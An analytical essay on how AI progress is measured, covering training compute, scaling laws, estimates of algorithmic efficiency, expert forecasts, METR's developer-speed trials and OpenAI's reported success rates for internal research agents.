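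Epoch attributes this to a change in where money is best spent. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, as on the post-training that follows. Then they found ways to train reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning. In Epoch's rough illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training matches one with $200 million of pre-training under the old methods.

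This saving can't keep total compute down for long. If post-training compute starts at 1% of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, one estimate Epoch cites, it matches pre-training after eight months. From then on, each tripling of post-training compute at least doubles total training compute. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5.

Final training runs also account for a shrinking share of how companies use their chips. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* notes that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of this spending pays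 for running models for customers, and FLOPs are a poor measure of the capacity to do that. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because agents also depend on memory and on connections between chips.

Even a developer willing to publish its training compute would have to decide what to count. If a large model generates the training data for a small one, the small model's total could include or exclude the compute used to train the large one.

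### Scaling laws

A chart with compute on the horizontal axis avoids the question of how fast budgets grow. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and plotted the loss, the measure of error in predicting text, against compute. With both axes logarithmic, the best results lay close to a straight line, which corresponds to

loss = a / C^0.05,

where C is training compute and a is a constant. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. The next 11% costs ten times as much. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. If budgets grow 5 times a year, a tenfold increase takes 17 months.

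The line describes one way of training, and a better way gives a better line. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most of a larger budget on a larger model, with only a modest increase in the amount of text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that the number of parameters and the number of tokens should grow in step, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Their fitted formula was

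loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

with N parameters and D tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, for which the formula gives 1.99. The new model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, for which it gives 1.94. The 6 × N × D rule puts the two at 5.0 × 10^23 and 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so Chinchilla improved on Gopher for nearly the same compute. On MMLU it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points higher.

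The constant 1.69 represents the part of text that no model can predict. The loss levels off as it approaches this floor, so the line can't stay straight forever.

A straight line on a scaling chart lets a developer predict the loss of a large model from small ones trained in the same way. It doesn't guarantee improvement on any particular task, and Lourie and colleagues found regular improvement on only 18 of 46. Average scores over many questions improve more regularly. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the Substack writer tmychow used Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, released over eight months, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. Scaling can work as predicted and still be a poor use of money. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's compute, did at least as well as tmychow's estimate predicts, but it disappointed some people, and Josh You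 of Epoch told Transformer that he thinks OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

### The falling cost of a fixed score

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much compute is needed to reach it each year. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. By 2019, training a network to that level took 44 times less compute than in 2012, a halving about every 16 months. Over the same period, chips that doubled in speed every two years would have become only 11 times faster.

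OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a post about the study, reports faster gains in other areas. In translation, the transformer needed 61 times less compute than a system from three years earlier. OpenAI's second Dota 2 program surpassed the first three months later, using a fifth of the compute.

Efficiency gains measured over short periods don't convert into sensible yearly rates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece from 2026, gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used perhaps a fifth of the compute. At that pace, efficiency would improve about 244 million times (5^12) in a year.

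For language models, the most cited estimate comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, which covers 2012 to 2023 and finds that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of 3 each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two other estimates, of 3 and 4. One of the two is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the other comes from the falling prices of open models, so their agreement with the study's figure gives it only limited support.

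The Epoch index allows another estimate. Ho and colleagues assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe in several sizes, and got 0.168 on average. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

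Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it have large effects. The Llama 2 models alone give a rate of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models give 20, but each generation had only four models. A low k means compute helps little, so the formula attributes more of the observed progress to better methods.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimates this progress at 16× to 60× per year. It fits a line through the models that, when released, had reached a given score with the least compute. Its data run from 2023 to 2025 and include post-training, so they cover the switch to reasoning models, which the 2024 study could not. They don't include the extra computation those models need in use.

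The choice of models raises the estimate too. Selecting models that set records for low compute favours those whose compute outsiders have underestimated, and if later years offer more models to choose from, this makes the line steeper. Ho and colleagues saw a similar difference in their own data, where the rate rose from 6 to 9 when they followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable.

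Distillation from a larger model can inflate any of these rates. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's ability with about 3% of the training compute. That reduction of more than thirtyfold is available only to someone who already has the larger model. Epoch's writer guesses that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Aaron Scher, who wrote the MIRI paper, guesses twentyfold a year overall, with an interval of 2 to 200.

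### Gains that grow with compute

All these methods assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that the 2024 study implied, removing important innovations from small models one at a time. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10, and others they looked up in published work accounted for less than another factor of 10. This left a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

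The researchers found the missing gains when they varied the compute. According to Epoch AI's description of their comparison, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The advantage therefore grew by a factor of about 2.6 with each tenfold increase in compute. If that rate held up to 10^23 FLOP, near the size of GPT-3's training run, this change alone would give an advantage of more than 13,000-fold.

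The rest of the large gain came mostly from Hoffmann's balance between parameters and training tokens. The benefit of this balance also grows with the compute budget, because under Kaplan's advice the number of tokens per parameter falls by nearly two thirds with each tenfold increase in compute, moving further from Hoffmann's ratio. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that scaling up a few ideas may largely explain progress that looks like the result of many separate ideas.

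The extrapolation is very long, since the LSTMs in the experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, a million times less than the scale in question. If each further tenfold increase in compute multiplied the advantage by 2 instead of 2.6, the estimate at 10^23 FLOP would be about 2,400. The experiments are good evidence that savings can depend on scale, but weak evidence of how large the saving is at the frontier.

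### How much of the progress came from scale

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade came from larger scale. The calculation treats efficiency gains as extra compute. If compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, the combined effect is the same as a 15-fold increase in compute with unchanged methods. On a logarithmic scale, compute's share of that increase is ln 5/ln 15, or 59%.

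| Efficiency gain per year | Where the figure comes from | Share due to compute growing 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, at 10^23 FLOP | 67% |
| 3-fold | the 2024 study | 59% |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 47% |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's guess | 41% |
| 60-fold | MIRI, upper figure | 28% |

The available estimates are therefore not enough to determine whether scale contributed more or less than half. If gains depend on scale, the question has no single answer, because each share depends on the order of the changes. For example, in going from an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP to a transformer at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, changing the design first saves a factor of 6.3 in compute, which is 28% of the total gain in logarithms. If compute is increased first, changing the design saves a factor of 26, or 49% of the total.

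Researchers are also an input to progress. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) treat AI research like any other industry, with output proportional to compute^0.2 × researchers^0.8. Doubling compute with the same number of researchers raises output by only 15%. They took the exponents from the share of costs that research organisations spend on pay, not from AI results. Their compute series covers all computers in the economy and assumes that AI's share of them is constant, although Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. The result gives reason to doubt that compute alone advances the field, but the 15% figure isn't reliable.

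The simplest evidence that scale alone does not explain progress comes from two models trained with equal compute. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. The newer model does far better on MMLU, and the gap corresponds to an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year. The comparison does not account for any help the newer model got from larger models through its training data.

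Better data may explain more of such gains than better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3 came almost six years after GPT-2, and tenfold yearly gains would make it a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet the two have broadly similar designs. Over those years, developers moved from training on raw web pages to training on filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they cared about. Surge AI, the company that judged the image bet, had more than $1 billion in revenue from this kind of work.

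Scale explains progress up to GPT-4 well, because training compute grew enormously and the most important new methods needed a lot of compute to produce large gains. It explains less of the progress that followed, when the best models improved a great deal with less than three times GPT-4's training compute. To separate the causes properly, researchers would have to train old and new designs on both old and new data at much larger scales. Gundlach's team kept its experiments small because it was short of compute, according to Epoch AI.

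## Comparing the charts with forecasts and with real work

The gap between models' measured progress and an earlier forecast is a rough guide to whether progress has been fast. Records of people's work provide another check, because a model can score higher on a benchmark without helping anyone get more done.

### Forecasts of test results

In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned the forecasting company Hypermind to run a prize contest. Entrants predicted what the best score on each of four benchmarks would be on 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The table compares their combined forecasts for 2022 with the results.

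| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying small photographs altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters badly underestimated progress in mathematics. They expected scores on MATH to reach about 52% only in June 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that forecast surprisingly high. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, were nearly right about videos and were too optimistic about the altered photographs.

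The size of the forecast error on MATH depends heavily on the deadline. Google published Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on 30 June 2022, the date the forecasts were for. The best earlier score listed in the Minerva paper is 6.9%. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast would have been almost six points too high instead of almost 38 points too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a larger tournament in 2022. It recruited AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on other kinds of questions. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Models from two companies achieved this in July 2025. On the tournament's benchmark questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with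 24.6% for the experts.

One way to measure surprise is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. An outcome forecast at 50% carries one bit of surprise, and each halving of p adds another bit. The Olympiad result therefore carried 5.4 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 for the experts. Both figures refer to the same five solved problems, so the difference comes entirely from the forecasters. Surprises can also share a cause. Anybody who underestimated language models in 2021 was likely to be wrong about MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad, so these should not count as three independent signs of fast progress.

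In 2025 the institute began to survey a standing panel of experts. The median member gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In September 2026 The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort* reported OpenAI's claim that an internal model had solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. If the proof holds, the solution came 14 years before 2040. This is compatible with the forecast, because a 60% chance by 2040 includes the chance of a solution by 2026. It would surprise only panel members who had given a solution that early a low probability.

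### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers, asking some when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when it will be possible to automate every occupation fully. The table gives the years by which the combined answers reach a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
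| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for machines doing every task hardly moved over six years, then moved 13 years closer in a single year. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys, so researchers may have changed their minds all at once about progress that had been going on for some time. The wording of the question affects the date far more than the year of the survey does. Doing every occupation is not obviously harder than doing every task, yet the 2023 survey's dates for the two are 69 years apart.

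The respondents in 2016 also expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026 and to drive a truck by 2027. ChatGPT was writing passable essays by the end of 2022, but nearly all trucks still have human drivers.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

Ford announced in 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel in commercial ride services by 2021. Argo AI, which was developing Ford's self-driving system, closed in 2022. Elon Musk predicted in April 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat of each car. Waymo had already opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, so the forecasts were wrong mainly about how long it would take to make such cars reliable and affordable in city after city. A car that needed rescuing on one trip in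 a hundred would score very well on most benchmarks but be too unreliable to use as a taxi.

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, also overestimated how fast test scores would rise. It predicted that agents would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year, when the best score was about 75%. The group later graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on its numerical measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

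The same scenario may have been too slow on another measure, how much AI accelerates AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi thinks that METR's finding of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic puts this acceleration several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. According to Zvi, who was hardly surprised himself, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. However, METR's range starts at 1.3, so it meets the top of Greenblatt's.

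These cases suggest that forecasters have tended to expect test scores to rise more slowly than they did, and machines to enter everyday use sooner than they did. The pattern is loose and has exceptions, such as *AI 2027* and the image bet, where forecasters expected a win in 2023 but it came in 2025. Still, it is a reason not to treat a surprising benchmark result as evidence that the effects on work will also come early.

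### A trial in which developers misjudged their own speed

In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial of whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly assigned the task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

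Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Before the trial, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed AI had saved them about 20%. METR also asked economists and machine learning researchers for predictions, and they expected cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

By these averages, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI takes 119 minutes with it, but developers remember it as taking 80. They had done the work themselves, on code they knew well, and still mistook a slowdown for a speedup. This may be partly because waiting for an answer and reading it feels easier than writing code, even when it takes longer. Someone who judges AI's progress from a few impressive samples has much less evidence than these developers had.

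The trial measured the tools of early 2025. It also excluded beginners and people working on unfamiliar code, who may gain more.

METR began a larger trial later in 2025. Developers who had taken part before were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the real gain was probably larger.

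One reason is that developers held back some tasks because they expected AI to speed them up and did not want to risk having to do them without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20%. If the developer submits only one of those four and the other six, the measured saving will be 7%.

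METR adds that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on each task hard to interpret. For example, three one-hour tasks take three hours when done one after another. If a developer runs three agents at once and finishes all three tasks in two hours, each task has taken twice as long, but the total time has fallen by a third. METR is therefore exploring other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

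### Measuring the gain in money

METR has also tried to compare people and agents by cost, using an "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this as the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy until spending reaches that level, and the person is the better buy beyond it.

The test case was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and METR's test, 82 recorded improvements cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of the main contributors and estimated that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of the hours went into ideas that failed. METR called this estimate very uncertain.

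Six models then tried to improve a version from March 2026, with up to $10,000 for each run. Their expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, though many were unoriginal. None of the models belongs to the newest generation, and the test was severe because people had already optimised the code 77 times.

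Earlier tests had shown the same weakness in agents with larger budgets. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites Stanford's 2025 summary of RE-Bench, the benchmark of research problems that METR uses in its time horizons. The best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours.

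### Agents inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published the most detailed records of how agents do on an AI company's own research tasks. For its report of 6 September 2026, OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded. It left out cases where the classifier could not determine the outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

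The November update reports how often agents complete tasks on their own. According to OpenAI, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varies widely with the kind of work. The table adds two figures from a Russian news report on the update, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

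| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% |

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in the tasks that researchers choose to delegate. If agents did only monitoring and serving code, at the success rates in the table, an increase in monitoring from 30% to 60% of the tasks would raise the overall success rate from 41% to 57% with no change in the agents. The September report gives some evidence of such a shift. It found notable growth in monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work at the top of the table. It also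 found that researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the success rate. The published figures do not show which effect was larger.

Other numbers from OpenAI measure effort or opinion. In October the median researcher's use of agents came to $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. When researchers were asked what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. Infobae adds that 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. People who value a tool this highly probably benefit from it, but METR's trial shows that their estimates of how much need to be checked against measured times.

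If AI research speeds up, models should eventually improve faster. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's internal capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's index for the whole frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The two indices use different benchmarks, so the 2.4-point difference is weak evidence of acceleration. Google's model safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant acceleration in AI research as a whole, although agents were taking over some parts of the work with people still involved.

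### Nine minutes, or a working day?

Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the company data undermine the famous charts. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. By his comparison, METR's chart would predict 80% time horizons of roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI from the models' scores on the Epoch index, which is 41 and 33 times as long. He adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the charts implied.

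A reader can roughly check the figure for OpenAI from the company's published rates by drawing METR's S-shaped curve through two points, one for each band. The points sit at the middle of the bands on a logarithmic scale, at 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
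| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last figure matches Naam's partly by luck, since only his includes an upward adjustment. The table also supports his claim about slow growth. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace of METR's chart, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months. But the 80% figures lie far outside the two bands and are very sensitive to small errors. If the October rate for the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

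Naam's choice of 80% is reasonable for someone who wants to rely on an agent. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, likewise objects that METR's usual 50% bar doesn't measure reliable performance. Using 80% also makes the gap look larger. At 50%, the figures are about 2.2 hours inside OpenAI and roughly a working week on METR's newest tests, which differ by a factor of about 18.

Naam raised OpenAI's reported figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The size of this correction matters a great deal when the success rate is high. If 15% of the requests were impossible, an agent that succeeded on 80% of the others would appear to succeed on only 68%. On the October curve, a 68% success rate corresponds to tasks of about 43 minutes, compared with 16 minutes for 80%. If more than 20% of the requests were impossible, even a perfect agent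 could not reach 80% at any task length. Excluding impossible requests makes sense when measuring the limits of the model, but not when measuring how often agents succeed at work, where people do make such requests.

The hours in the two kinds of data also mean different things. METR timed people new to each project, who may take up to ten times as long as an expert. Nathan Witkin objects in Transformer that the people timed were also a very small and biased sample. OpenAI's times are an AI classifier's estimates. If those estimates are for a researcher who knows the code, and the full factor of ten applies, Naam's gaps shrink to factors of about 3.3 and 4.1. At one doubling every four months, work inside the companies would then be seven or eight months behind the chart instead of about 20.

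Researchers also don't choose at random which tasks to give agents. They may choose a task because it looks easy or because everyone else has failed at it. Comparing Google's nine minutes with OpenAI's 16 therefore can't show which company has the better agents.

Zvi's alarm over METR's Anthropic report is compatible with Naam's argument because the two concern different quantities. A company's models could improve twice as fast as before on an index of well-specified tests while its agents still failed at one in five 20-minute jobs. The evidence for a large gap between benchmark tasks and daily work is good, since even a tenfold correction does not close it. The evidence that the gap is widening is much weaker, because it depends on a few months of data at a success rate that is hard to measure.

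### Adoption and revenue

Adoption and revenue measure how much people use AI, and they can rise or fall while its capability stays the same. Margondai and colleagues cite a survey in which 39.4% of American adults under 65 reported using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, nearly double the share who used a personal computer three years after its introduction. But a computer cost thousands of dollars, while anyone with a web browser could try ChatGPT for free. By late 2025, 21% of American workers said they did at least some of their work with AI, up from 16% a year earlier, but a worker who uses AI to write one email a month counts the same as one who runs agents all day. According to The Tribune, OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users and 2.5 million business customers. Revenue gives more weight to heavy users, but it also depends on price. If a company halves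 its price and customers buy 50% more, its revenue falls by a quarter even though use of the same model has risen.
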